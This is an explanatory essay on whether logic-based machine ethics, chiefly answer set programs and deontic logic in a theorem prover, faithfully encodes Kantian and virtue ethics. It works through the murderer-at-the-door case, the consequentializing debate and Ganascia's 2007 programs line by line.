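# Can logic-based machine ethics represent Kantian and virtue ethics faithfully?

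## The theories, the programs and the dispute

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to try to build machines whose behaviour takes ethics into account. One approach is to write an existing ethical theory in formal logic and have a computer derive from it which acts are right and which are wrong. The resulting rules or axioms are an encoding of the theory. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, encoded an Aristotelian and a Kantian ethics as short logic programs, and argued that one programming language can describe both theories that judge acts by their consequences and theories that judge them by duty. Critics reply that some encodings of this kind only pick the least bad outcome, despite being labelled Kantian or Aristotelian. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, complains more broadly that work in machine ethics rarely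 engages with the philosophical literature. The dispute is over whether these encodings represent Kantian and virtue ethics or only use their vocabulary, and judging it takes some knowledge of both the theories and the programs.

### What makes an act right

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the three main families of ethical theory using the example of a woman who helps an elderly man being harassed by teenagers on the subway. A consequentialist approves because she spared the man pain and humiliation, which outweigh the teenagers' lost amusement. A deontologist approves because she did her duty to help people in distress. A virtue ethicist approves because she showed benevolence and courage. A program that printed "permissible" would agree with all three, but that output alone wouldn't show that it represents any of their theories.

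Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the best-known version, act consequentialism, as the view that an act is right if and only if the total good it produces, minus the total bad, is greater than for any incompatible act open to the agent on that occasion. On this view, past events don't in themselves affect whether an act is right. If I promised yesterday to help you move house, a classic utilitarian (a consequentialist who counts only pleasure and pain) thinks the promise matters only because breaking it may now make somebody unhappy.

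Deontologists judge acts by rules and duties, such as the duty to keep a promise. Many of them, especially Kantians, also consider what the agent intended. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of John, who wants to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and accidentally tells her the truth, so she arrives early. A Kantian still condemns what John did because he meant to mislead her.

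Virtue ethicists start from character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a virtue is a well-entrenched disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways, and to do so for certain reasons. Someone who never cheats only because honesty is good for business, or because they fear being caught, does not have the virtue of honesty. An honest person takes "That would be a lie" as a strong, though perhaps not overriding, reason against saying something. She also needs practical wisdom, which is the ability to understand which features of a situation matter and to act well in it. This usually comes only with experience. *Virtue Ethics* adds that nobody has yet published a detailed specification of that understanding, which makes it hard to encode in a program.

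### Kant's two formulas

Kantian ethics is the deontological theory that programmers have tried hardest to encode, partly because Kant stated its basic principle in a sentence. The principle applies to maxims, which Kant defines in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* as the subjective principles on which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* gives a maxim three parts: a type of act, the kind of circumstance in which the agent will do it, and the end he means to achieve. The same outward act can therefore fall under different maxims.

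The Formula of Universal Law requires us to act only on maxims that we can at the same time will as universal law. Kant's example is a man who needs money and can get a loan only by promising to repay it, which he knows he can never do. His maxim is to borrow money and promise repayment whenever he believes himself short of money, although he knows he will not pay. If everyone in distress acted this way as a matter of natural law, nobody would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them "as vain pretense". The maxim fails because the man can get his loan only if lenders believe his promise.

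Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction this is, but it is not a prediction that lying will turn out badly. Kant distinguishes the moral command from a similar piece of prudential advice: "do not make lying promises, or you will lose your credit if people find out". The advice is a hypothetical imperative, so it binds only someone who wants to keep his credit, while the moral command is categorical and binds him whatever he wants. An encoder who derives the ban from the borrower's lost reputation has therefore encoded the prudential advice instead of the moral command.

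Many commentators describe Kant's universal law test as a four-step procedure in which one states the maxim, recasts it as a law of nature that all rational agents follow, asks whether anyone could conceive of acting on it in that world, and, if so, asks whether a rational agent could will to do so. The lying promise fails at the third step, which gives a perfect duty, one that allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination. A policy of never helping anybody passes the third step, since a world of people who ignore one another is conceivable, but fails at the fourth because the person who wills it will sometimes need help. That gives an imperfect duty to help others sometimes and to some extent. The test therefore sorts acts into more than two categories, and a program with a single contradiction test covers only part of it.

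Kant's second version, the Formula of Humanity, requires treating humanity, in oneself and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Here the reason the lying promise is wrong is closer to common sense, because the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing to him or share the borrower's end in doing it. The word "merely" matters because people constantly use one another as means, often properly. A passenger who pays the agreed fare may use a taxi driver this way because the driver can consent to the arrangement. Humanity is in the first place a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of his other ends, rather than a quantity for him to increase.

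### The murderer at the door

In 1797, the French writer Benjamin Constant published the case of a murderer who asks you whether your friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in your house. Constant wrote that "a German philosopher" would call it a crime to lie to the murderer. He thought that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He tied duties to rights instead, arguing that we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

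Kant took the remark as aimed at him and replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He made the case harder by supposing that the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no, and he still ruled out the lie. He argued that we owe everyone truthfulness in statements we cannot avoid making. On his view, the liar does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer, but he wrongs humanity in general because he does what he can to undermine trust in declarations and the force of contracts. Kant rejected Constant's middle way because exceptions would destroy the universality that makes something a principle.

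Kant also made a stranger argument about luck. Suppose you lie to the murderer that your friend is out, but your friend has in fact slipped out unnoticed, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant held that you may justly have to answer for the death, because the neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house if you had told the truth. He was assigning responsibility, not estimating which answer would more probably save the friend. In his view, a liar is responsible for whatever follows from the lie, however unforeseen, while any harm that follows from telling the truth is an accident.

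Timmermann's *Introduction* (2025) to a study of the essay traces the story to Augustine's account of Firmus, a bishop who would neither lie to the emperor's messengers nor betray the man he was hiding. Timmermann also points out that neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door, and that Kant never asks the householder to volunteer the hiding place, though some mocking readers have supposed he does.

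Ganascia moved Kant's case of the murderer at the door to occupied France, with the Gestapo in the murderer's place, and used it to compare his programs. His Kantian program derives that one must tell the truth. Singh's encoding, also Kantian, proves that lying to the murderer is permissible. Singh follows the contemporary philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues that a murderer who hides his purpose is himself a liar, so the maxim is really one of lying to liars. Both results can reasonably be called Kantian, so anyone who uses the case as a test has to decide beforehand whether the right answer is the one Kant gave in 1797 or the one a later Kantian thinks he should have given.

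### How to read an answer set program

Ganascia and several later researchers wrote their encodings in answer set programming (ASP). The programmer describes a problem as a set of rules, and software called a solver computes the program's answer sets, each representing one solution. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes the basic forms a rule can take. A rule has a head and a body, and `head :- body.` means "the head holds if the body holds", with commas for "and". A rule without a body is a fact, and one without a head is a hard constraint, which removes every answer set in which its body holds. Some programs also use "or" in the head, meaning that at least one of the alternatives must hold.

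Capital letters stand for variables, which the solver replaces with every constant in the program. So the rule

`wrong(A) :- lie(A), not excused(A).`

makes any act A wrong if it is a lie and the program gives no way to derive that it is excused. The word `not` is negation as failure: the solver treats a statement as false because it cannot derive it. If the programmer later adds `excused(a1).`, the conclusion `wrong(a1)` disappears. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because new information can take an old conclusion away.

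ASP has a second negation, classical negation, written `-` or `¬`, which requires proof that something is false. The choice of negation can change which acts a program permits. In an encoding of Constant's principle, for example, a rule that permits lying to P when `not deserves_truth(P)` holds allows lies to every stranger about whom the program has no information. If the rule uses `-deserves_truth(P)` instead, it allows lies only to people whom the program can show to be undeserving.

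Ganascia describes an answer set as a minimal set that satisfies all the rules, which is approximately right but admits some sets that are not answer sets. Lecture slides from UNSW contain a program with the fact `a` and the rules `c :- a, b.` and `d :- a, not b.` The set {a, b, c} satisfies this program and no proper subset does, yet it is not an answer set, because nothing in the program supports `b`. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) gives the exact test. The test takes a candidate set S, deletes every rule whose body contains `not x` for some x in S, and removes the remaining `not` expressions from the other rules. S is an answer set if it is a minimal model of the resulting program, meaning that S satisfies the program and no proper subset of S does.

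Four lines are enough to try this by hand on the murderer's question:

```
asked.
truth :- asked, not lie.
lie :- asked, not truth.
:- lie.
```

The candidate {asked, truth} is an answer set. The third line is deleted because it contains `not truth` and `truth` is in the candidate. The second line loses its `not lie` and becomes `truth :- asked.` The remaining rules make only `asked` and `truth` true, which matches the candidate and does not violate the constraint. For {asked, lie}, the second line is deleted and the third becomes `lie :- asked.`, but the result violates the constraint in the fourth line, so the candidate fails. The set {asked} also fails, because it contains neither `truth` nor `lie`, so both rules lose their `not` expressions and together make both answers true. A set containing both answers fails because both rules are deleted, leaving nothing to support either answer.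 The program therefore has one answer set, in which the householder tells the truth.

Adding the rule `murder :- truth.` records that telling the truth will lead to murder. The verdict doesn't change, because the hard constraint still excludes the lie whatever else happens. Adding a second hard constraint, `:- murder.`, leaves the program with no answer set. Specialists call such a program incoherent, and a dilemma takes this form when every rule is absolute.

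A weak constraint penalizes an answer set that violates it instead of ruling it out. It begins with `:~` and has a weight in square brackets, which sets the penalty. If `:~ lie. [1]` and `:~ murder. [2]` replace the two hard constraints, both answers are available again. Lying has a penalty of 1 and telling the truth has a penalty of 2, so the solver selects the answer set in which the householder lies. If the weights are swapped, it selects the one in which he tells the truth.

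The programmer can also assign levels, in which case the solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level before moving to the next. Under the definition in *Technical Report* (2018), which is about combining human annotations of text, the solver collects penalties as a set, so two violations with identical entries count once. An encoder who wants lies by two people to carry twice the penalty of a lie by one has to write something like `:~ lie(P). [1,P]`, which keeps the entries distinct by naming the liar.

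### Deontic logic and theorem provers

Other researchers start from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It is a kind of modal logic, in which a formula can be true at some possible worlds and false at others. Ordinary modal logic has an operator for what holds at all the worlds neighbouring a given one, and deontic logicians replace it with an operator O, for obligation. Singh uses a dyadic version, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. Singh can therefore write that someone who has lied ought to apologise, without implying that everybody ought to.

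Singh uses Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover, because working out by hand what follows from a page of such axioms is slow and error-prone. The user types in definitions, axioms and a claim, and the software searches for a proof or checks one that the user supplies. A companion tool, Nitpick, looks for countermodels, which are situations where the axioms hold and the claim is false. Singh added the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom to an existing Isabelle version of dyadic deontic logic, in about 100 lines. Nitpick showed that the formula did not already follow from the underlying logic, then found a model in which all the axioms hold, so the enlarged system is consistent. These results do not establish that the axiom is what Kant meant, because a prover guarantees only the steps from premises to conclusion and the user is responsible for the premises.

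### Why researchers turned to logic

Ganascia's reasons were partly philosophical. He argued that a purely declarative description clarifies an ethical system and shows how it differs from its rivals, and that anyone can run it on new situations because solvers exist. Dyoub and colleagues add that people can read logical rules, and that a system built from them can give the grounds for a decision. Isabelle can also list the facts a proof relied on. Singh contrasts this with Delphi, a neural network trained on human moral judgments. An early version gave the answer that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy, and nobody could trace where that answer came from because there was no explicit theory behind it.

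The other attraction was the handling of exceptions. Ganascia presents moral rules as default rules, which hold unless something defeats them, as do Dyoub and colleagues, and negation as failure handles such rules neatly. This suits Constant very well, but Kant's essay on lying denies that the duty of truthfulness has any exceptions, so anyone encoding that essay must leave the feature unused. Explicit rules also contain only what somebody thought to include. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, observes that a bare axiom against causing harm would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient, and that axioms about acts alone cannot distinguish a company that reduces pollution out of duty from one that does it for publicity.

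Explicit rules let a reader check line by line whether a program represents a theory, by asking what makes each predicate true, whatever its name suggests, and which part of the theory each rule represents. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that translating human knowledge into a program risks losing or distorting it, and that computer scientists who don't consult a philosopher may misinterpret the theory they implement. Their survey suggests that a system's label does little to establish which theory it implements. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted 49 papers by the type of ethics each system implemented, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four.

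## Deciding what a faithful encoding must preserve

Someone who calls a program Kantian may mean that it matches Kant's theory in verdicts, permitting and forbidding the same acts. Or they may mean that it matches the theory in structure, reaching its verdicts from the considerations that make acts right or wrong on Kant's theory, in the order Kant gives them.

Matching a theory's verdicts can be very easy. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, points out that anyone can reproduce any set of verdicts with a list of dos and don'ts, one for each verdict. A program made of such a list could match Kant's verdict on every listed act and contain none of his ethics. Sachs distinguishes a theory's verdicts from its determination claim, which identifies the facts that ground an act's rightness or wrongness, and the list reproduces only the verdicts.

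Moral philosophers have long argued about whether anything in a moral theory matters beyond its verdicts, mostly in the debate about consequentializing. To consequentialize a theory is to restate it as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome, with the ranking chosen to give the same verdicts. The debate matters for encoding because a solver that minimises penalties searches for a highest-ranked outcome, whatever theory the programmer intended to encode.

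### From a ban on lying to a ranking of outcomes

Suppose the theory to be restated consists of the single absolute rule "never lie". The consequentializer begins by counting more things as part of an outcome. Utilitarians tend to count only what an act causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to count everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. The outcome of my lying therefore includes the lie, and a ranking can place that outcome lower for this reason even if the lie does no further harm.

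The next step, counting lies as bad, is enough to condemn a pointless lie but fails when one lie would prevent several. Two lies are worse than one, other things being equal, so the ranking favours my lying to stop two other people from lying, which the rule forbids. Making every lie much worse doesn't help, because the other people's lies get worse too. Making every lie infinitely bad doesn't help either. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, considers this approach for killing and objects that a million killings would then be no worse than one, so an agent who could kill one person to prevent two killings would be free to kill or refrain.

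The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking. Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* gives a short proof that a single shared ranking won't work. His example is about killing, but it works equally well for lying. Hans, Franz and Jens can each prevent the other two from lying by telling a lie himself. H is the outcome in which only Hans lies, H&F is the one in which Hans and Franz lie, and so on, and > means "is better than".

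- An extra lie always makes things worse, so H > H&F and J > J&F.
- To forbid Hans to lie, the ranking needs J&F > H. Since H > H&F, it follows that J&F > H&F.
- To forbid Jens to lie, the ranking needs H&F > J. Since J > J&F, it follows that H&F > J&F.

The last two results contradict each other, but the contradiction disappears if Hans and Jens have separate rankings. Such rankings are agent-relative, meaning that an outcome's place depends on whose ranking it is.

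The ranking must also specify how bad my own lie is. Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that if I may not lie even to prevent many future lies, I must treat my lying now as many times worse than other people's lies and my own future lies. The comparison with my own future lies makes the ranking time-relative as well. If the ban is absolute, my lying now must be infinitely worse, so every outcome in which I lie now ranks below every outcome in which I don't. An agent who always chooses a top-ranked outcome then never lies.

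The Footian Procedure, a general recipe named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, skips these steps. It ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. You can't use this ranking to compute verdicts, because you need all the verdicts before you can write it down.

Some philosophers deny that the ranking has to be agent-relative. Howard keeps a single scale of value and counts a killing as worse when the agent thinks of it in the first person, as something "I myself" do. Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that there are agent-neutral versions of deontology. But most of the debate concerns agent-relative rankings.

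### Whether the restatement loses anything

James Dreier holds that consequentializing a moral theory loses nothing. In passages that Schroeder quotes, Dreier argues that only the verdicts of a moral view matter, and that a theory and its consequentialized counterpart are "notational variants", like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. His reason is that our ordinary idea of a good outcome has too little content to be separated from the idea of what we ought to choose. If "the best outcome" only means "the one to choose", then every moral theory requires choosing the best outcome.

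Many theories treat goodness as only one of the things that bear on choice. Schroeder cites Robert Nozick's sketch of a theory on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, while the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has good reason to call happiness a kind of goodness but not the constraint, and a single ranking hides that difference. An encoder who agreed with Dreier would only have to check verdicts, but Schroeder says that Dreier offers little support for his claim about goodness and himself calls it a hunch.

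Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, compares moral theories that give the same verdicts to rival systems in astronomy. Until the seventeenth century, Ptolemy's earth-centred system predicted the same observable positions of the stars as the sun-centred one but explained less. The comparison fits programs even better, because philosophers can stipulate that two theories agree in every possible case, while someone encoding a theory can test only some cases. If two programs agree on every case tested, the one that contains the theory's reasons is more likely to get the next case right.

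Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, defends consequentializing without claiming that explanations are unimportant. He thinks a ranking can be part of a Kantian explanation, and he constructs a theory called Kantsequentialism to show how. In this theory, the value of persons grounds a duty to respect them. That duty grounds a duty to adopt the end of not treating them merely as means, and this end helps to determine which prospects an agent ought to prefer. An act is permissible if the agent has no alternative whose prospect the agent ought to prefer. The ranking therefore settles what is permissible, but the explanation starts from the value of persons. Schroeder notes that defences like Portmore's and Dreier's are incompatible, since a restated theory can't improve on the original if it is the same theory.

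Portmore acknowledges that Kantsequentialism is not quite Kant's theory. He rejects Kant's claim that persons have a worth that nothing else can outweigh, so his theory permits one murder if it is the only way to prevent hundreds. He could match an absolute ban by giving the end of not murdering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of anything else could outweigh it. But he grants that the two views would still differ about why murder is never permissible. The modified theory would forbid murder because not murdering comes first among the agent's ends, whereas Kant's puts murder off limits in the pursuit of any end. So even a philosopher who favours the restatement accepts that it could match Kant's verdicts on murder without matching the structure of his theory.

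Emet thinks that agent-relative rankings also get the reason for the ban wrong. If one outcome is worse than another, it deserves more disfavour. A ranking that forbids John to kill one person to stop George from killing two therefore implies that John should disfavour his one killing more than George's two. Emet finds this self-centred. He notes that nobody thinks their own good deeds deserve special favour. Someone who insisted on helping a stranger himself, when Jane could help that stranger slightly better, would look like a "glory-monger". He thinks a plausible defence of the ban has to mention the victim, for instance her dignity or the respect the agent owes her.

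Portmore replies that his theory, Kantsequentialism, doesn't tell people to keep their hands clean. Suppose you have poisoned one person and Yasmin has poisoned two, and you have enough antidote to save either your victim or both of hers. An agent who cared most about not being a murderer would save his own victim. Kantsequentialism can tell you to save the other two, because you have already treated your victim merely as a means and nothing you do now can change that. This answers the charge of self-centredness fairly well, but it relies on counting instances of treating people merely as means instead of counting killings, and two rankings with the same form can disagree because they count different things.

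Schuessler offers deontologists a way to do without agent-relative value. In his view, my truthfulness is worth exactly as much as yours, but each of us is accountable for our own. He compares moral agents to managers who each look after one of a firm's accounts. The money belongs to the firm, and a manager should help colleagues where possible, but not by running up losses on her own account. Someone can therefore refuse to tell a lie that would prevent other people's lies without thinking that his own lies are worse than theirs.

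One can also restate a utilitarian theory in Kantian form, by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure minus pain. Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, argues that if philosophers can consequentialize a plausible theory, they can just as readily "deontologize" it. So being able to restate Kant's ethics as a ranking is no evidence that it was a ranking all along. For the same reason, a critic of an encoding has to do more than produce a ranking that gives the same answers.

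### Theories that resist restatement

All of this assumes that a ranking can at least match a theory's verdicts. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that no ranking can do this for some theories. He breaks consequentialism into several conditions, including agent neutrality and the absence of moral dilemmas, and describes moral theories that violate them. Consequentializers who use agent-relative rankings reject agent neutrality as a condition, so part of the disagreement is about what "consequentialism" should cover.

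Dilemmas are harder to represent with a ranking. In what Brown calls a prohibition dilemma, every available act is wrong, but an ordinary ranking of a few options always has at least one at the top, and the agent may choose it. Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others propose a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option has another above it. Brown denies that consequentialists can use such a ranking. Weak constraints in ASP can't produce one, because the solver compares total penalties. If A's total is lower than B's and B's is lower than C's, then A's must be lower than C's.

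Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* that the difficulty extends to standard readings of Kant and Aristotle. On those readings, both philosophers judge an action partly by the agent's reasons for it. Hurley borrows Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee, and compares him with a virtuous customer who also pays. Both do the type of act that a just person would do, but only the virtuous customer acts justly. Kant similarly says that a shopkeeper who deals honestly out of self-interest acts in accordance with duty but not from duty.

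The consequentializer therefore faces a dilemma. If the ranking leaves out reasons, it ranks the two payments equally and misses a verdict that is important to the theory. If it includes reasons, the best outcome becomes the one in which the agent does the right act for the right reasons. Specifying which acts and reasons are right takes the whole original theory, so the ranking matches the theory's verdicts only by repeating it.

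Critics answer that saying someone acted justly or from duty judges the agent's character or will, not the act. Hurley's argument requires only that his reading of Kant and Aristotle be plausible, and it is. Even an encoder who sides with the critics should include the agent's reasons, because they affect what the agent does next. The gangster might stop paying if he learned that the security camera was broken, or keep the extra if the barista gave him too much change. A program that records only the payment has no basis for predicting either.

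### Consequences for logic, economics and decision theory

Researchers in several disciplines use consequentialist structures to represent other moral theories because the structures are convenient. Schroeder argues that this format makes some moral ideas hard to notice, though he doesn't object to its use in principle and thinks logicians and economists have gained a lot from it.

Schroeder's example from logic is a system by Paul McNamara that orders possible worlds by how morally acceptable they are. He worries about how it ranks "better-but-wrong" acts, which are forbidden although their outcomes are better than those of permissible alternatives. One example might be a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. A single ordering can place the doctor's act no higher than just below the worst permissible act, beside giving slightly too little to charity, which seems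 wrong in a quite different way. A logician could recover the distinction by keeping separate orderings for goodness and constraints, but users of the combined ordering are unlikely to look for it.

In economics, the problem comes from default methods. Analysts who compare the cost-effectiveness of health programmes can account for how benefits are distributed, and many agree that distribution matters, but they seldom depart from the simplest calculation, which just adds up the benefits. Schroeder cites Christopher Murray, who in 1996 discussed the evidence that people care about distribution but left distribution out of the disability-adjusted life year, a summary measure of health, because the evidence conflicted.

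The decision theorists Colyvan, Cox and Steele have asked deontologists how they would rank an act with an equal chance of fulfilling an obligation and of being morally neutral. Schroeder points out that a Kantian may reasonably refuse to answer. If duties apply to maxims, an agent's act either satisfies the obligation or doesn't, regardless of probability. Colyvan, Cox and Steele acknowledge that their models "misrepresent or make opaque" a deontologist's justifications.

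### One ban on lying in four versions

The differences between these rankings are easy to see in a small answer set program. An agent called `me` must either lie or tell the truth now, at time 0:

```
lie(me,0) :- not truth(me,0).
truth(me,0) :- not lie(me,0).
```

In one case, a lie of mine prevents five lies by others:

```
other(1..5).
lie(P,1) :- other(P), truth(me,0).
```

The expression `1..5` is shorthand for five separate facts, so there are five other people, and all of them lie at time 1 if I tell the truth now. In a different case, a lie now prevents five lies of my own later:

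```
later(1..5).
lie(me,T) :- later(T), truth(me,0).
```

The programmer adds the rules for one case and then one of these four versions of the ban. The text after each `%` is a comment, which the solver ignores.

```
:- lie(me,0).            % hard constraint
:~ lie(P,T). [1,P,T]     % everyone's lies
:~ lie(me,T). [1,T]      % only my lies
:~ lie(me,0). [1]        % only my lie now
```

| Version | My lie prevents five by others | My lie now prevents five of mine later |
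|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Truth (lie excluded) | Truth (lie excluded) |
| Weak, everyone's lies | Lie (penalty 1 against 5) | Lie (1 against 5) |
| Weak, only my lies | Truth (0 against 1) | Lie (1 against 5) |
| Weak, only my lie now | Truth (0 against 1) | Truth (0 against 1) |

A program that penalises everyone's lies is a program for minimising lying, whatever its programmer calls it. If it penalises only the agent's own lies, the agent will correctly follow an absolute ban when it could lie to prevent other people's lies. But it will still tell one lie now to avoid telling several later, which an absolute ban forbids. Testing only the first case would miss this mistake.

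Some theories don't require telling the truth in both cases. Portmore discusses Joe, who has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house and can keep either his promise to Mark or his promises to the other two. Intuitively, he should break one promise to keep two, but he shouldn't break his promise to Mark so that David can keep David's own promises to Bill and Frank. Someone encoding common-sense views about promising might therefore want to penalise all of the agent's own violations equally, whether present or future. The same approach would poorly represent an absolute ban on lying.

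Schuessler would object to the setup of the second case. A free agent can refrain from lying both now and later, so the case needs an explanation of why only a lie now could prevent the later ones. The questionable line is `lie(me,T) :- later(T), truth(me,0).`, which treats my future lies as events that happen to me. If the programmer deletes it and gives me a free choice at each time from 0 to 5, there are 64 answer sets. Penalising everyone's lies, or all of mine, then selects the single answer set without lies. The hard constraint and the penalty on my present lie each leave 32, because they require the truth at time 0 but don't restrict later choices. To cover later lies, the programmer would have to rerun the program at each later time, treating that time as the present.

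The hard constraint `:- lie(me,T).` would forbid me to lie at any time. But in the original second case it leaves no answer set, because lying now violates it and telling the truth now leads me to lie later. Even with a hard constraint, the programmer has to decide whose lies the ban covers and at what times.

In the table, the hard constraint and the penalty on my present lie give the same answers. They give different answers once something else is at stake. In the murderer's case, if murder carries the larger penalty, the agent lies under the weak constraint but not under the hard one. Portmore distinguishes a side-constraint approach, on which an agent's other ends can never make a restricted act permissible, from a teleological approach, on which they could in principle. The programmer can restore the truthful answer by moving the penalty for lying to a higher level than the one for murder,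 written `[1@2]`. This lexical priority is the closest weak constraints come to making a lie infinitely bad.

Even so, the two versions differ when the agent has no truthful option. If the programmer adds `:- truth(me,0).`, the hard constraint leaves no answer set. The weak constraint lets the solver return the lie as the optimal answer, since it is the only one left. A user who reads "optimal" as "permitted" will conclude that the lie is permitted. To prevent this, the program has to treat an act as permitted only if its penalty for lying is zero.

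A ban with exceptions can be a hard constraint rather than a weak one, so the program doesn't have to weigh or add up anything. Schroeder reports an example from Frances Kamm that puts the exception inside the ban. If one may kill only to save at least 50 lives, then killing to save fewer than 50 is absolutely banned. In ASP this is `:- kill(me), saves(N), N < 50.`, as long as the program always records a number for `saves`, including 0.

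### Questions to put to an encoding

*Are its inputs the ones the theory uses?* The four bans on lying take only the liar and the time as inputs. They omit the purpose of the lie, so they can't represent a maxim, and they omit the person who hears it, so they can't represent the respect that Emet thinks explains the ban. They would also treat an honest shopkeeper and a merely prudent one alike. The names of the inputs don't show whether they match the theory's, so an encoder should check what makes each one true. A penalty on `lie(me,T)` could mean that my lies are worse than yours or that I am accountable only for mine, so anyone judging it has to look at the rest of the program.

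A faithful encoding should derive a theory's verdicts from its principles, not take those verdicts as premises. The constraint `:- lie(me,0).` gives Kant's answer to the murderer's question because somebody who already knew that answer wrote it down. Every program has to start from premises, but which premises are legitimate depends on the theory. An encoding of the Ten Commandments can start from a ban on false witness, whereas an encoding of the Formula of Universal Law should derive the ban on lying promises. One way to check is to delete every line that marks a particular kind of act as wrong and see which verdicts the solver can still derive.

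A faithful encoding must change its verdict when, and only when, the theory requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a believer who thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills us to maximise pleasure minus pain. He agrees with a utilitarian about every act. But if he became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, he would have to call it right, and the utilitarian would not. Changing a premise can likewise distinguish two encodings that had given the same verdicts. It is just as useful to change something that should make no difference. Under an absolute ban on lying, the number of lies that my lie would prevent is irrelevant, so the verdict should be the same whether it would prevent one or five hundred, and whether I or someone else would tell them.

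## Finding a ranking of outcomes inside the rules

Ganascia applied all three of his 2007 programs to the murderer's question, and they are short enough to check line by line. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, objects that Ganascia renders both Aristotle's ethics and Kant's "improperly in consequentialist terms". Wright spends only a few sentences on this objection before moving on to a different worry about law, so we need to go through the rules to decide whether it is fair.

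In each program, a person performs an act if it achieves the person's goal (here, answering the question) and passes a filter. The Aristotelian filter lets through any act that the solver can't show to be unjust. The Kantian filter requires the act to fall under the person's maxim, and Constant's filter requires a principle that covers the act. One constraint requires me to give an answer, and another forbids me to give two. As printed in the paper, the second constraint uses the predicate `action` where it needs `act`, so, taken literally, it would never apply.

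The rules below are in current notation, with shorter names and without the conditions that list which people and acts exist.

### The Aristotelian program

Ganascia takes Aristotle to require the best available action, which he equates with the least unjust one. Four rules define it:

```
beaten(A,C) :- consequence(A,C), consequence(A,D),
               worse(D,C), not worse(C,D).
worst(A,C)  :- consequence(A,C), not beaten(A,C).
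just(A)     :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(D,C), not unjust(A).
unjust(A)   :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(C,D), not just(A).
```

The first two rules find the worst consequence of each act, and the other two compare acts by those consequences. Ganascia says an act is just if its worst consequences are no worse than those of other acts. The rule itself is a little looser, since an act needs only one alternative with a worse result to be a candidate for being just.

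For the murderer's question, he adds facts about the situation and about what is bad:

```
consequence(A,A).
consequence(truth,murder).
worse(lie,X)    :- not better(lie,X).
worse(murder,X) :- not better(murder,X).
better(X,X).
```

Telling the truth has two consequences, the truthful statement and the murder, and the murder is the worse of them. The only consequence of lying is the lie. So the solver has to compare a murder with a lie, and these rules make each worse than the other, because no fact puts either one ahead. Each answer can then come out just or unjust, which gives four combinations:

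| | Lie just | Lie unjust |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth just** | Removed (two answers) | I tell the truth |
| **Truth unjust** | I lie | Removed (no answer) |

This agrees with Ganascia's report that half the answer sets contain the truth and half the lie. He breaks the tie by adding the fact `better(lie,murder).` A lie is then no longer worse than a murder, the solver can't derive that telling the truth is just, and only the answer set with the lie remains. Adding `better(murder,lie).` instead would leave only the answer set with the truth. The outcome therefore depends on one handwritten line, and Ganascia acknowledges that this preference must be stated "without any justification".

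Ganascia also published a journal version, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, and Wright's account of it seems to contradict Ganascia's. Wright quotes a rule from it that makes a lie worse than anything except a murder (or the lie itself), then says that all the answer sets require telling the truth. If the program also ranks murder as worse than a lie, as the conference version does, the trace gives the opposite result, for the same reason as when Ganascia added `better(lie,murder).` Wright's result would follow only if no rule ranked murder as worse than anything. But Wright also quotes Ganascia's remark that, without the exception for murder, some answer sets make lying unjust and others make murder unjust. No answer set could make murder unjust unless murder ranked as worse than something. So Wright's report is probably a slip, and both versions favour the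 lie once the programmer has ranked it as better than murder.

Despite the slip, the objection is correct about this program. The fact `consequence(A,A)` makes every act one of its own consequences. A consequentializer starts with the same step, and it is the only way the program can count a lie as bad in itself. Everything else depends on `worse`, which the user can fill with utilitarian, Epicurean or religious values. None of the rules refer to the agent's character or reasons, whereas Wright describes virtue ethics as above all about good judgment. Larroque (2014), in *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones*, a set of slides that covers Ganascia's programs, classifies the predicates `just` and `worse` under consequentialist ethics, alongside egoism and utilitarianism, and leaves out Aristotle.

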